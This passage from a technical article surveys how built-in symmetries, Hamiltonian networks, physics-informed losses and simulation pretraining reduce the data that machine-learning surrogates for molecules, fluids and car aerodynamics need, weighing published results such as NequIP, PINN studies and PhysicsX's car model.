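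The same kind of estimate shows which symmetries a network cannot practically learn from transformed copies of its training data. Swapping identical atoms changes nothing physical, but 30 neighbouring atoms can be listed in about 2.7 × 10³² different orders. Almost all current networks for atoms therefore build in this symmetry and the one for shifts in position, and the dispute is mostly about whether to build in rotation as well.

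Augmentation leaves small errors because the network learns the symmetry only approximately. A user can reduce them by rotating the input several ways, turning each prediction back and averaging the results, but this multiplies the computation needed for each prediction. In a small experiment, *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) found that an augmented network with this averaging matched an equivariant one exactly, and that without it the augmented network usually missed the target accuracy. The exact match is to be expected, since the equivariant network in that test also averaged over rotations.

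### Learning an energy instead of a motion

Symmetries and conservation laws are closely related. Emmy Noether proved in 1918 that, for a broad class of physical systems, energy is conserved if the laws governing the system do not change over time. Designers can build energy conservation into a model by using a Hamiltonian network. *Learning Neural Hamiltonian Dynamics* (2022) traces this idea to the 1990s, and Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski introduced the modern version in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2019).

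An ordinary network for a pendulum takes in the angle q and the momentum p and predicts how fast each is changing. A Hamiltonian network predicts a single number H, which plays the part of the energy, and gets the motion from Hamilton's equations:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p

dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

For the pendulum that Greydanus and colleagues simulated, the true energy is H = p²/2 + 6(1 − cos q). The equations then give dq/dt = p and dp/dt = −6 sin q, which is the equation of the hanging lamp with b = 6 and no friction. The network starts without this formula and learns H as follows:

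1. It takes in q and p and returns a value for H.
2. The software differentiates the network to find how H changes with q and with p.
3. Hamilton's equations turn these two slopes into predicted rates of change.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to bring the predicted rates closer to the measured ones.

To make a forecast, a solver adds up the predicted changes over many short time steps. H stays constant along the way because

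dH/dt = (∂H/∂q)(dq/dt) + (∂H/∂p)(dp/dt) = (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0

This is true for any weights, even random ones. The network conserves its own H, which resembles the real energy only to the extent that training has succeeded.

Greydanus and colleagues trained a Hamiltonian network and an ordinary one on 25 noisy pendulum trajectories of 30 points each. Both predicted the rates of change about equally well, with test errors of 0.036 for the Hamiltonian network and 0.035 for the ordinary one. In long forecasts, the Hamiltonian network had the smaller error in energy, 0.025 compared with 0.042. For a weight on a spring, its energy error was about 450 times smaller than the ordinary network's.

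Kemunto, Gaba and Tewe (2026), in *A matched-integrator evaluation of Hamiltonian neural networks on pendulum and Kepler dynamics*, found a larger gain for the pendulum. After about 16 full swings, the Hamiltonian network's energy had drifted 42 times less than the ordinary network's, and the squared error in its path was 15.8 times lower. They note that their time-stepping method is not guaranteed to preserve a learned energy of this general form, so a computed path can still drift slightly.

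These tests compare accuracy with equal training data, so they don't directly show how many examples the design saves. The saving is probably small for predicting the next instant of a pendulum's swing, but it may be substantial for two orbiting bodies, where the Hamiltonian network's test error was about a tenth of the ordinary network's.

Friction breaks the assumption. On measurements from a real pendulum, which gradually slowed down, the Hamiltonian network's test error was 0.0060, nearly three times the ordinary network's 0.0022. It has no way to represent a loss of energy, so its pendulum swings for ever. Greydanus and colleagues conclude that friction needs a separate model. One option is to add a term to the second equation:

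dp/dt = −∂H/∂q − c·p

For the pendulum this gives dH/dt = −c·p², so the energy can only fall, and the network has one more number to learn, c. But whoever builds the network has to know that the friction takes this form.

Hamiltonian networks also need the momentum, which depends on mass and which a camera cannot record. A Lagrangian network avoids this by learning a different function, L, the kinetic energy minus the potential energy, from positions and velocities. The motion follows from

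d/dt (∂L/∂q̇) = ∂L/∂q

where q̇ is the velocity. Solving this for the acceleration requires second derivatives of the network, which makes training slower. *Velocity-Inferred Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2025) instead estimates velocities from successive positions and uses them in place of momentum. This is legitimate when each velocity corresponds to exactly one momentum, as it does for a pendulum.

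### Forces between atoms

The best measurements of how much data a built-in symmetry saves come from chemistry. An interatomic potential predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each one. A learned potential is a surrogate for slow quantum-mechanical calculations. *E(3)-Equivariant Graph Neural Networks for Data-Efficient and Accurate Interatomic Potentials* (Batzner, Musaelian and colleagues, 2021) introduced NequIP, a network that handles directions equivariantly. Like a Hamiltonian network, NequIP learns an energy and derives the forces from the gradient of that energy, so the forces conserve energy.

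NequIP, trained on 133 structures of water and ice, predicted forces more accurately than DeepMD, an earlier network trained on 133,500. Its force error for liquid water was 12.2 meV/Å (thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström), against 40.4 for DeepMD, and its force errors for ice were less than half as large as DeepMD's. DeepMD predicted the energies better, with errors of 0.7 to 1.0 meV per molecule against 1.7 to 12.7 for the same version of NequIP. The two networks differ in many ways, so the thousandfold reduction in training data cannot be attributed entirely to symmetry.

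Each structure also contains more information than the small numbers suggest. A structure with N atoms supplies one energy and 3N force components. For a lithium compound with 83 atoms, that makes 250 numbers per structure. NequIP's average force error on this compound fell steadily with more data:

| Training structures | Force error (meV/Å) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 109.9 |
| 100 | 28.4 |
| 1,000 | 8.3 |
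| 2,500 | 4.9 |

This corresponds to a β of about 0.56, so halving the error takes 3.4 times the data.

To isolate the cause, Batzner and colleagues removed NequIP's directional features, so the network used only plain numbers such as distances. With 1,000 examples of aspirin, the force error rose from 8.5 to 41.9 meV/Å. On water, they varied the training set from 10 to 1,000 structures and found that the directional features made the learning curve steeper, so the error fell faster as they added data. This surprised them, because better network designs usually lower the curve without changing its slope, as Hestness and colleagues had found for language and images. Simple vectors were enough to change the slope, and more complex directional features only lowered the curve further.

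Both versions are fully symmetric under rotation, however, so the experiment shows the benefit of tracking directions inside a symmetric network. It doesn't compare a symmetric network with one that lacks the symmetry.

### Whether large networks still need it

AlphaFold 3 (2024), which predicts the structures of proteins, dropped the equivariance built into AlphaFold 2. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) describes a wider move away from built-in equivariance among models trained on large datasets. Supporters of this move argue that augmentation gives similar accuracy with simpler and faster networks. Those who prefer built-in physics reply that symmetries are truths about the world, so making a network rediscover them is wasteful. Creed, Rein and colleagues consulted leading developers for *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models*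 (2026) and treat the question as open.

*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared an equivariant transformer with an ordinary one on simulations of solid objects that fall and collide. Each network had to predict the next moment from the previous two. With little data, the equivariant transformer did much better, but data augmentation closed the gap when the ordinary transformer trained on the same examples thousands of times.

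With practically unlimited data, the equivariant network's error was still about half the ordinary network's for every amount of computing tested. According to a curve fitted to the results, the ordinary network would need about 13 times the computing to catch up. Much of this advantage could disappear in practice, because computing was measured in arithmetic operations rather than training time. Training times for the same number of operations differed by up to a factor of ten, partly because the equivariant network's software used the hardware less efficiently.

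Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, make the strongest case for building symmetry into the network. They trained four networks on up to 34 million molecular structures. In all four networks, each atom repeatedly exchanges information with its neighbours.

| Network | How it handles rotation | β | Data for half the error |
|---|---|---|---|
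| Unconstrained | No built-in symmetry | 0.31 | 9.4 times |
| EGNN | Vectors | 0.39 | 5.9 times |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles | 0.50 | 4 times |
| eSEN | Complex directional features | 0.75 | 2.5 times |

If these slopes continue, the advantage of built-in symmetry grows with the amount of data. When Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained on 1% of the data for 100 passes, augmentation with rotated copies kept the unconstrained network from memorising its examples, but the gap between it and eSEN still widened as they used more compute. The four networks differ in more than symmetry, though. GemNet-OC, for instance, models interactions among four atoms at a time.

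Bigi and colleagues got a different result with PET, a transformer that does not have rotational symmetry built in. On a standard set of molecules, PET had lower energy errors than the same eSEN design in all seven categories and lower force errors in five. A 730-million-parameter version roughly tied with eSEN at identifying stable crystals, scoring 0.924 to eSEN's 0.925. PET needed more passes through the data, three times as many in the molecular test, but each pass took less computation.

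These findings conflict less than they seem to. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used a basic unconstrained network because ordinary transformers were unstable in their tests, so their slope of 0.31 may not apply to PET. Bigi and colleagues compared finished models and did not measure which learns from fewer examples.

*A recipe for scalable attention-based MLIPs* (Qu, Wood and colleagues, 2026) tested one network design with different amounts of data. The network, AllScAIP, learns rotational symmetry from examples but can receive extra information about angles and distances. With 4 million training structures, removing this information raised the force error by 10%. With 102 million, removing it raised the force error by only 2.5%, slightly improved the energy predictions and made the network more than three times as fast. *Benefit of Structured Representations* (2026) found a similar pattern in image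 recognition, where building in rotational symmetry added 21 percentage points of accuracy on a small dataset and 0.18 on a large one.

Even Qu and colleagues kept energy conservation built in, because they expected it to be harder to learn than rotational symmetry. Predicting forces directly, rather than deriving them from an energy, is two to three times as fast. But Bigi and colleagues found that networks that do this often perform worse in simulations, even when their test errors are equal or lower.

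Learned symmetry can also fail in ways that an average error does not show. Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, found that PET's typical violation of rotational symmetry was only 10% of its total error for energies and 31% for directly predicted forces. But when they trained it to predict a very fine directional pattern in a molecule's electron density, it learned nothing in 2,000 passes and predicted zero. Giving it more detailed directional inputs fixed this. Equivariant networks have a similar weakness if their designers limit the angular order to save computing. Abbott and colleagues found that such networks often did no better than predicting zero on finer patterns in gold.

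*Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (Hänseroth and Dreßler, 2026) tests potentials against exact physical requirements, including correct behaviour under rotation. After fine-tuning, one potential was more accurate on standard tests, but simulations that used it began to fail.

Both sides broadly agree that built-in structure helps when data is scarce. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) offers a compromise for that case. It trains an ordinary network so that its internal representation changes predictably when the molecule rotates. This cut the force error from 600 meV/Å with augmentation alone to 255 meV/Å. Both errors are very large, so the resulting potential is far from competitive.

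Engineering datasets, with hundreds or thousands of runs, are at the small end of the dataset sizes used in all these experiments. Built-in symmetry should therefore help engineers a great deal if their problems have symmetries.

### Gravity, walls and roads

Molecules can take any orientation, but every car in DrivAerML faces the same way, with the road below it and the wind in front. Rotating the car, road and wind together would leave the physics unchanged, but building this symmetry into a network doesn't help if all its cars already share one orientation. Rotating the car alone changes the flow, so a network whose predictions didn't depend on the car's orientation relative to the road and wind would be wrong. Brehmer and colleagues had the same problem with falling objects, and their equivariant network was valid only because the direction of gravity was one of its inputs and rotated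 with the scene.

Left and right are still interchangeable. A run with the wind from the left also gives the answer for the mirrored car with the wind from the right, which could halve the number of crosswind runs. In a headwind, mirroring a symmetrical car gives the same car again, so it adds no data. Even doubling the data with new runs would have cut the pressure error on the DrivAerML cars by only about 12%, judging by the learning curve that Sharpe and colleagues measured.

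Symmetry can also mislead a network when the object is symmetrical but its behaviour is not. If a transformation leaves the input unchanged, so that g·x = x, then

f(x) = f(g·x) = g·f(x)

and the output must have the same symmetry as the input. Suppose an engineer compresses a straight, symmetrical tube until it buckles. A real tube bends to one side because of some tiny flaw, but an equivariant network that receives only the perfect shape cannot choose a side.

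Bigi and colleagues describe a similar case in titanium. In one crystal arrangement, the forces on the atoms cancel exactly, but the arrangement is unstable, like a pencil balanced on its point. An equivariant network leaves the atoms there forever, whereas PET's small errors pushed them into a more stable arrangement.

Some symmetries are only approximate. For example, a rolled metal sheet is almost equally stiff in every direction. For such cases, *A Unified Framework for Vision Transformers Equivariant to Discrete Subgroups of O(2)* (2026) suggests imposing many symmetries early in training and relaxing them later, or imposing fewer of them in the later layers. It leaves open how to choose the symmetries for a given task.

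Energy conservation in the Hamiltonian form is a poor fit for most engineering. A 1,500-kilogram car at 56 km/h has about 180 kilojoules of kinetic energy, and a frontal crash turns nearly all of it into bent metal and heat. A Hamiltonian network that tracked only the motion of the parts would have to return that energy to motion, as if the car were made of springs. Turbulent air behind a moving car also steadily turns the car's kinetic energy into heat.

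Conservation of mass is more useful. At 140 km/h air hardly compresses, so as much air must flow into any small region as out of it. A network can guarantee this by predicting a different field, A, and computing the velocity from it as

v = ∇ × A

The curl of a field (∇ ×) has no net outflow anywhere, so the velocities conserve mass whatever the network's weights are. This rules out many wrong answers but leaves many others, because only one of the flows that conserve mass also obeys Newton's second law around a particular car. No similar formula yields only the flows that obey both laws, since finding such a flow means solving the Navier–Stokes equations.

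## Putting the equations into the training loss

Designers who cannot build an equation into a network can still penalise the network for violating it. Training works by reducing a number called the loss, which normally measures only the error on the training examples. A physics-informed network has an extra term:

L = L_data + λ L_PDE

L_data is the usual error on the examples. The PDE residual is the amount by which a predicted field fails to satisfy the governing equation, and L_PDE is the average of its square. The weight λ sets how much L_PDE counts. Computing a residual does not require running a solver, so L_PDE can supply information that would otherwise have to come from more examples.

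### One training step

Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis introduced the physics-informed neural network, or PINN, in 2017. Suppose one has to find the temperature of a thin aluminium bar as it cools. The experimenter knows the starting temperatures and keeps both ends at 20°C. The network takes in a position x and a time t and returns a temperature u, which should obey

∂u/∂t = τ ∂²u/∂x²

where τ is about 0.0001 square metres per second. One training step goes as follows:

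1. The algorithm picks a few thousand positions and times, and the network returns a temperature for each. At one of these points it returns 48°C.
2. The software differentiates the network. At this point, the predicted temperature is rising by 0.05 degrees per second, and its second derivative in x is −1,000 degrees per square metre, so the point is hotter than its surroundings.
3. The software computes the residual, ∂u/∂t − τ ∂²u/∂x². According to the equation, the point should be cooling by 0.1 degrees per second, so the residual is 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15.
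4. The algorithm averages the squared residuals, adds the squared errors in the starting and end temperatures, and changes the weights slightly to lower the total.

It repeats this many thousands of times. The starting and end temperatures are essential. Without them, a network could predict 20°C everywhere and have a residual of exactly zero, because a constant temperature satisfies the heat equation even when it doesn't describe the bar being modelled.

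This training uses no solver-generated examples, so a PINN can in principle work without training data. If the experimenter has some thermometer readings, she can add them to L_data and let the algorithm adjust τ together with the weights, which gives her a measurement of τ.

### One case or many

This network describes one bar with one set of starting temperatures, and it must be retrained for a different set. A PINN is therefore an alternative to a solver, and it is usually slower. A physics-informed neural operator uses the same kind of loss, but its input describes the case to be solved, for example by giving the starting temperatures or material properties. After training, it can predict new cases like any other surrogate.

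A PINN can also cover many cases if it receives their parameters as extra inputs. *Solving all laminar flows around airfoils all-at-once* (2025) trained one network on a wide range of airfoil shapes and flow conditions, using the equations and no solved examples. Training took 4.6 days, and the average errors were 4.6% for lift and 1.1% for drag. According to the paper, the method does not beat an ordinary solver when only one case needs solving. It also covers only laminar flow, which has no turbulence.

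### Heat through a mud wall

The easiest way to see how much data the extra term saves is to compare two networks that differ only in their loss. Khan, Raees and Fatima (2026), in *A Physics-Informed Neural Operator for Thermal Ranking of Low-Cost Wall Materials*, made this comparison for houses in rural Sindh, Pakistan. Their networks predict the temperature at every depth in a wall over 24 hours from nine parameters, including the wall's thickness and conductivity, the indoor and outdoor temperatures and the strength of the sun. Both networks started from the same random weights and trained on the same examples in the same order.

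| Training examples | Peak temperature error, data only (°C) | With physics loss (°C) | Whole-field error, data only | With physics loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.468 | 0.380 | 0.153% | 0.132% |
| 300 | 0.388 | 0.281 | 0.092% | 0.090% |
| 600 | 0.229 | 0.233 | 0.066% | 0.071% |
| 1,200 | 0.209 | 0.206 | 0.058% | 0.053% |

The peak is the highest temperature on the inner surface, which matters most to the people inside. For the peak, 150 examples with the physics loss matched 300 without it. The benefit was much smaller for the whole field, where 150 examples with the physics loss matched about 185 without it, if we interpolate between the data-only results.

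With 600 examples or more, the networks differed little. Khan and colleagues repeated the training three times at 600 and found average peak errors of 0.246°C without the physics loss and 0.234°C with it, well within the variation between runs. They did not repeat the training on smaller sets, so the exact data saving there is uncertain. Their results may underestimate it, because the physics-informed networks were still improving when training stopped.

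The physics loss therefore helped the network when it had few examples, but did not make it learn faster as examples were added. From 150 to 1,200 examples, the peak error fell with a β of about 0.39 without the physics loss and 0.29 with it.

The advantage faded partly because every field from the solver already obeys the heat equation almost exactly. A network that closely reproduces 1,200 of these fields therefore has a small residual even without the penalty, which leaves the penalty little to correct. The residual was also computed only on the walls in the examples, since the two networks differed only in their loss.

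The residual also left out much of what determines the temperature. Khan and colleagues computed it only inside the wall, not at the two surfaces, where heat from the sun and the air enters. The network therefore had to learn the effects of the indoor temperature, the outdoor temperature and the sun from the examples, and these three account for about 90% of the variation in the peak.

The study is a clean test, but its data saving had little practical value because the solver produced all 1,500 cases, including the test cases, in minutes. Halving the data would be worth much more for airliner simulations that cost $1,000 each, but turbulent air doesn't obey such a simple equation.

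### Fifty trajectories or two hundred

A harder test showed a larger reduction in the data needed. Bamdad and colleagues trained their operator, PENCO, on five equations that describe how materials separate, crystallise or grow in thin films, and compared it with two data-only operators. The table gives the error at the last of 100 time steps for 50, 100 and 200 training trajectories, using the better data-only operator in each case. PENCO's loss here weights the physics at 0.25 and the data at 0.75, before a scaling factor.

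| Equation | Data only (50 / 100 / 200) | PENCO (50 / 100 / 200) | Physics only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen–Cahn (phase separation) | 36% / 11% / 6% | 8% / 4% / 2% | 6% |
| Cahn–Hilliard (phase separation, fixed amounts) | 21% / 20% / 19% | 19% / 9% / 4% | 19% |
| Swift–Hohenberg (pattern formation) | 24% / 15% / 11% | 8% / 7% / 5% | 11% |
| Phase-field crystal | 35% / 15% / 11% | 10% / 6% / 4% | 10% |
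| Molecular beam epitaxy (film growth) | 66% / 69% / 73% | 21% / 9% / 3% | 15% |

On four of the five equations, PENCO did at least as well with 50 trajectories as the data-only operators did with 200. Its advantage did not shrink as it had for the wall. On the Cahn–Hilliard equation, it grew from almost nothing to a factor of nearly five. PENCO also did best on four of the five equations when the starting state was a sphere, star or ring instead of the random patterns it had trained on.

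However, the baselines were weak. All the networks were small, with two layers, and most trained for only 50 passes through the data, a tenth as many as in one baseline's original study. On film growth, the data-only error rose as the number of trajectories increased, which suggests that poor training was a bigger problem than a lack of data. PENCO took four times as many training steps with 200 trajectories as with 50, so its improvement is partly due to longer training.

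PENCO's physics loss also includes more than a residual. One term advances the current state by one step of a conventional solver and penalises the network for predicting anything else. Each such step is in effect another training example, not included in the count of 50 trajectories. With 50 trajectories, the version that used only the physics terms matched or beat the mixed one on every equation except Swift–Hohenberg. Most of the accuracy apparently came from the solver-based and physics terms, and the trajectories became useful only in larger numbers.

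As with the wall, the data was quick to generate. Bamdad and colleagues produced 250 trajectories per equation in about four to five minutes, so even 2,000 would have taken less than an hour.

### Why the loss is hard to minimise

Adding the governing equation to a surrogate's loss can also make training much harder. *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks* (Krishnapriyan and colleagues, 2021) showed this on very simple problems, including a pattern that moves sideways at constant speed without changing shape. A PINN could solve this problem at low speeds but failed at higher ones. The network was large enough to represent the answer, but the training algorithm could not find it. Training at a low speed first and raising it gradually, or training on one stretch of time after another, reduced the error by a factor of up to 10 to 100.

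Part of the difficulty is that the terms in the loss compete. For the aluminium bar, the data term is in °C² and the residual term is in (°C/s)², so their relative size depends on the units and doesn't reflect their importance. If λ is too small, the equation has no effect. If it is too large, the network may predict a constant temperature such as 20°C, which satisfies the equation but doesn't fit the data. Khan and colleagues chose λ = 0.01 after trying three values. PENCO has four more weights inside its physics term, two of which change during training.

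The residual also weights errors very unevenly. Suppose the predicted temperature of a long bar is wrong by a ripple of 0.1 degrees. The ripple's second derivative is inversely proportional to the square of its wavelength, so it is 10,000 times larger at a wavelength of one centimetre than at one metre. In the squared residual of a steady problem, the short ripple therefore counts 100 million times as much, although both temperature errors are the same size. The training algorithm has to take tiny steps to avoid overshooting on the short ripples, and with steps that small it hardly corrects the long ones.

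Mathematicians call such a problem ill-conditioned. *An analysis and solution of ill-conditioning in physics-informed neural networks* (2024) connects the training failures of PINNs to the ill-conditioning of the equations they have to solve. Stiff equations, in which some changes happen far faster than others, cause similar trouble.

The loss can also be higher for a sharp, accurate solution than for a blurred one. At a shock wave, for example, the air pressure jumps over a tiny distance. If a network spreads the jump over a width w, the residual there is roughly proportional to 1/w. The squared residual is then proportional to 1/w², and adding it up over the width gives a total proportional to 1/w, which grows as the shock gets sharper.

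High-order derivatives also make each training step slower. The Cahn–Hilliard equation contains fourth derivatives, and the software computes each derivative by differentiating the calculation of the previous one. If each differentiation tripled the work, a fourth derivative would take 81 times as much computation as the prediction. Khan and colleagues avoided this by approximating the derivatives with differences between neighbouring grid points. But on their grid, even the solver's fields had a small residual, so the penalty could not push the network all the way to the exact answer.

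Later training methods have fixed some of these problems. A network can follow an artificial flow that settles into the steady one in small steps, each of which is an easier problem than finding the steady flow directly. *An analysis and solution of ill-conditioning* solved the flow around a three-dimensional wing this way, and *Physics-informed neural networks for shock capturing in inviscid flows around an airfoil* (2026) applied the same idea to shocks. The 2026 paper argues that networks can represent shocks and that the difficulty is guiding training towards them.

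Better optimisers help too. SOAP, a recent one, adapts its steps to the shape of the loss, which reduces the conflict between terms. *Physics-Informed Transformer operator for the prediction of three-dimensional turbulence* (2026) credits it with a breakthrough in the accuracy of turbulence simulations by PINNs. According to *Physics-informed Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (PIKANs) for noise-robust reconstruction of boiling heat flux* (2026), SOAP can process training points in batches, whereas some earlier optimisers had to process them all at once, which limited them to small problems. The same paper places more training points where they are most needed, such as at the edges of bubbles.

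### When the equation is incomplete

RANS lacks an exact equation for the effect of turbulence and uses an approximate model instead. A better optimiser cannot fix this. Suppose an engineer trains a network on time-averaged LES data and adds the RANS equations to the loss. The two loss terms conflict, because a perfect copy of the LES data would violate the RANS equations wherever the turbulence model is wrong. Raising λ would then pull the network away from the LES data, which are more accurate. She could instead use the exact averaged equations, but then she would need the eddies' contribution at every point, from the LES runs or from another network.

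Training a PINN is laborious even with a turbulence model. *Deep Learning-based Algebraic Reynolds Stress Closures for RANS Simulations of Turbulent Flows* (2026) trained one for comparison with its own method. The network had to satisfy six coupled equations, and training ran for up to 300,000 passes before switching to a second optimiser. The paper also tested four different weights for the data.

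A PINN can sometimes find the missing part itself, as it can find τ for the bar. *Using Physics Informed Neural Network (PINN) and Neural Network (NN)* (2025) used one to estimate an unknown viscosity in a turbulence model from highly accurate simulation data. The equation had only one space dimension, yet the paper reports "serious problems in making the PINN converge". The remedies included a larger network with a different non-linear function.

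### Wings and cars

In *Fluid Intelligence*, Ashton and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet applied PINNs successfully to complex large-scale problems such as external aerodynamics, the flow around cars and aircraft. Most of the results since 2024 that seem to contradict this concern much easier flows. Engineers compare flows by the Reynolds number, which is speed times size times the fluid's density, divided by its viscosity. High values usually mean turbulence. The Reynolds number is about 12 million for a car 4.6 metres long at 140 km/h, but it was 5,000 for the three-dimensional wing, close to the limit for laminar flow over that shape. The work on shocks leaves out viscosity, and therefore friction and turbulence.

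Toma, Ganapathisubramani and Symon (2026) came closer to practice in *Mixed data-source transfer learning for a turbulence model augmented physics-informed neural network*. They combined a PINN with a turbulence model and updated a pretrained network with measured velocities around an airfoil at Reynolds numbers of 10,000 and 75,000. Its predictions matched the full set of measurements much better than those of PINNs trained on the measurements alone. This is a useful way to fill in the gaps between instruments, but the flow was two-dimensional, its Reynolds number was at most 1/160 of the car's, and the network reconstructed a flow that had already been measured.

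The best counterexample is *Toward Generalizable Graph Learning for 3D Engineering AI* (2026), which trained a surrogate on about 7,000 simulations of actual car shapes (three DrivAer-style bodies) and tested it on about 1,500 more. Its loss included conservation of mass, a rough form of Bernoulli's law (pressure falls where air speeds up), and a requirement that friction act along the surface. These terms consistently improved predictions compared with training on data alone, though training took longer.

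This surrogate is not a PINN in the sense Ashton and colleagues meant, because its loss contains only a few simple consequences of the flow equations, not the full equations. The extra terms improved accuracy with the number of training simulations fixed at 7,000, but this result doesn't show how many simulations they could replace. The 2025 verdict therefore still holds for full turbulent flow around a car, but simpler physical terms can help an ordinary surrogate.

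Physics penalties may help least with an unfamiliar car. *Surrogate-Newton coupling enables fast and reliable steady CFD for out-of-distribution geometries* (2026) points out that a penalty during training does not guarantee reliable predictions on shapes unlike those in the training set. The penalty influences the network's weights during training, but nothing forces later predictions to obey the equation. If the equation is known, an engineer can still compute the residual for the new car. If it is too large, she has to train the network further on that car or pass the prediction to a solver to reduce it.

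## Pretraining on simulations

A firm that starts work on a new car has no simulations of it, but may have thousands of simulations of other cars. Pretraining a network on these gives it a simulation prior, knowledge it gains from simulated data before engineers fine-tune it on a few simulations of the new car. In tests published in 2026, pretraining reduced the number of new simulations needed by 20% to 94%. But pretraining can take tens of thousands of simulations, so the overall saving depends on who pays for those and how many new problems engineers use the network for.

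### What carries over to a new car

Air flows around all cars in broadly similar ways. It comes to rest against the nose, where the pressure is highest, speeds up over the bonnet and roof, and breaks away at the back, leaving a wake of low pressure. The pressure has the same upper limit on every car, because air at these speeds can push no harder than it does when the car stops it completely. PhysicsX uses this limit to detect faulty simulations. A network with random weights has to learn all of this from simulations of a new car, whereas a pretrained network already predicts it roughly and needs those simulations only to correct details, such as where the air leaves the rear window.

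Crashes have common patterns too. In a frontal crash, the load enters through the bumper and travels back along two long rails into the floor and the sills. The rails are thin-walled metal boxes, which fold in similar ways in many vehicles.

Other knowledge does not carry over. Frontal crashes contain little information about how a door gives way when another car hits it from the side, and training on only one grade of steel cannot teach a network how a stronger one folds. Differences between solvers also matter. PhysicsX tested an earlier network on other groups' datasets, which had different cars and solver settings from its training data, and concluded that each difference significantly reduced accuracy.

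Networks can even fail on a simpler version of a problem they have already learned. Ma, Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Data-Efficient and Generalizable Neural Operators via Fundamental Physics Knowledge*, tested published networks, several of them pretrained on many different equations, on the Navier–Stokes equations and then on the same equations without pressure and viscosity. Their errors were between 0.8% and 5.6% on the full equations but between 13% and 31% on the simplified ones. The networks that did better on one version also did better on the other, so they had learned something that both versions share. But the larger errors suggest that they had not learned the separate effect of each term, since a network that had should have stayed accurate when two terms were removed.

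### Poseidon and a smaller successor

Poseidon (2024) was an early attempt to cover many equations with one network. Herde and colleagues pretrained it on two-dimensional flows. It has versions with 21 million, 158 million and 629 million parameters. The largest takes inputs on a grid of 128 by 128 points, according to *Pre-Generating Multi-Difficulty PDE Data for Few-Shot Neural PDE Solvers* (2025). That is about 16,000 points, roughly a ten-thousandth of the number of cells in one DrivAerML run.

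Fine-tuning does not always need solver data. *Physics-informed fine-tuning of foundation models for partial differential equations* (2026) adapted the smallest Poseidon model to the Poisson equation, and one version used only the PDE residual, with no solved examples. Larger Poseidon models did not do significantly better on this problem.

*SPUS* (2025) also casts doubt on the need for a very large network. It introduced a pretrained network with only 36 million parameters and compared it with Poseidon on six new problems. The smaller network did better on three, equally well on one, slightly worse on another (an error of 0.0069 against 0.0068) and worse on the last. The pretraining data can also come from simpler physics than the target problem. Pretraining on the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, reduced the data the network needed for problems that include it.

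Both networks work on regular grids, which suit flows in a box much better than the detailed surface of a car. The companies that wanted to predict real vehicles built new datasets and new networks.

### Pretraining on 444 cars

In August 2026, PhysicsX released PX-Car-Aero-v1, a network for car aerodynamics. The company pretrained it on 33,203 RANS simulations of 444 cars, with a median of 88 variants per car, all at a wind speed of 30 metres per second. One part of the network processes the shape of the car's surface. Other parts use the result to predict the pressure and friction at any point on the bodywork, and the pressure and velocity at any point in the air. An engineer therefore does not have to build a mesh of the surrounding air, which can take far longer than the prediction.

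PhysicsX measured the benefit of pretraining by training two copies of the same network, one pretrained and one with random weights, on the same new simulations. The main test used variants of a production SUV, simulated with a hybrid of RANS and LES like the one used for DrivAerML. The pretraining data included neither this vehicle nor simulations from this type of solver.

With 25 new simulations, the pretrained network correctly predicted whether drag would rise or fall between two variants 85.6% of the time, compared with 68.3% for the network trained from scratch. With 7 simulations, the pretrained network scored 76.8%, while the other did barely better than guessing. The pretrained network needed 84.4% fewer simulations to reach 85%, and it was the only one to reach 90%. It also needed 75% to 86% fewer simulations to reach most of the accuracy targets for air velocity. PhysicsX summarizes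 these savings as about 80% less data.

On DrivAerML, a dataset made by other researchers, the saving was smaller, at 30% to 70% depending on the target. With 7 simulations, the pretrained network correctly predicted the direction of drag changes 90% of the time, but the network trained from scratch caught up at 55 simulations. With 110 simulations, the pretrained network's errors on the other measures were still 14% to 32% lower.

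These saloons are easier to learn than the SUV, so pretraining can help less. Pretraining also does not remove the need for a large dataset. With 25 simulations, the pretrained network's error in surface pressure was 8.4%, about twice the 3.9% that Sharpe and colleagues reached by training a different network from scratch on 400 of the cars.

The gap closes because a network without pretraining eventually learns the same things from new simulations. On the SUV, reaching 85% took about 25 simulations with pretraining and, going by the 84.4% saving, about 160 without it, so pretraining saved about 135. If it always saved 135, it would cut only 13% of the simulations from a project that would otherwise need 1,000. PhysicsX's percentage savings didn't shrink this quickly over the middle of the range it tested, but they apply only to small datasets.

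PhysicsX ran all these tests itself and offers the network to customers on its own platform. It repeated the comparison with three random selections of data, but two of its choices may have favoured the pretrained network. It used the same training settings for both networks, without looking for settings that would better suit training from scratch. And when only the pretrained network reached a target, PhysicsX recorded the saving as 100%, which can raise the average for difficult targets.

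PhysicsX also varied the number of cars in the pretraining data, while keeping the number of new DrivAerML simulations at 12:

| Pretraining | Correct direction of drag change | Pressure error | Velocity error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 21% | 30% |
| 12 cars | about 89% | about 18% | about 26% |
| 192 cars | about 93% | about 11% | about 20% |

Each doubling of the number of cars, from 12 to 192, reduced the pressure error by about 12%. At that rate, halving the error takes about 50 times as many cars. Beyond 192 cars, the predicted fields continued to improve, but the predictions of drag changes hardly did. These results, which PhysicsX calls preliminary, suggest that pretraining on more cars will help, but slowly.

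Pretraining may help more when designers vary many parameters at once. On the SUV, the pretrained network needed about as many simulations for 21 shape parameters as for 6, while the network trained from scratch needed more for 21.

### Crashes and an unfamiliar truck

In December 2026, Mistral announced Crashtral, a network pretrained on crash simulations. According to Razzaq (2026), in *Mistral AI Releases Crashtral, a 1.5B Crash Simulation Foundation Model*, the dataset contains 55,049 finite element simulations of ten publicly available vehicle models. Mistral used about 40,000 of these, covering eight vehicles, for pretraining. In every simulation, the vehicle hits a rigid wall head-on at 56 km/h.

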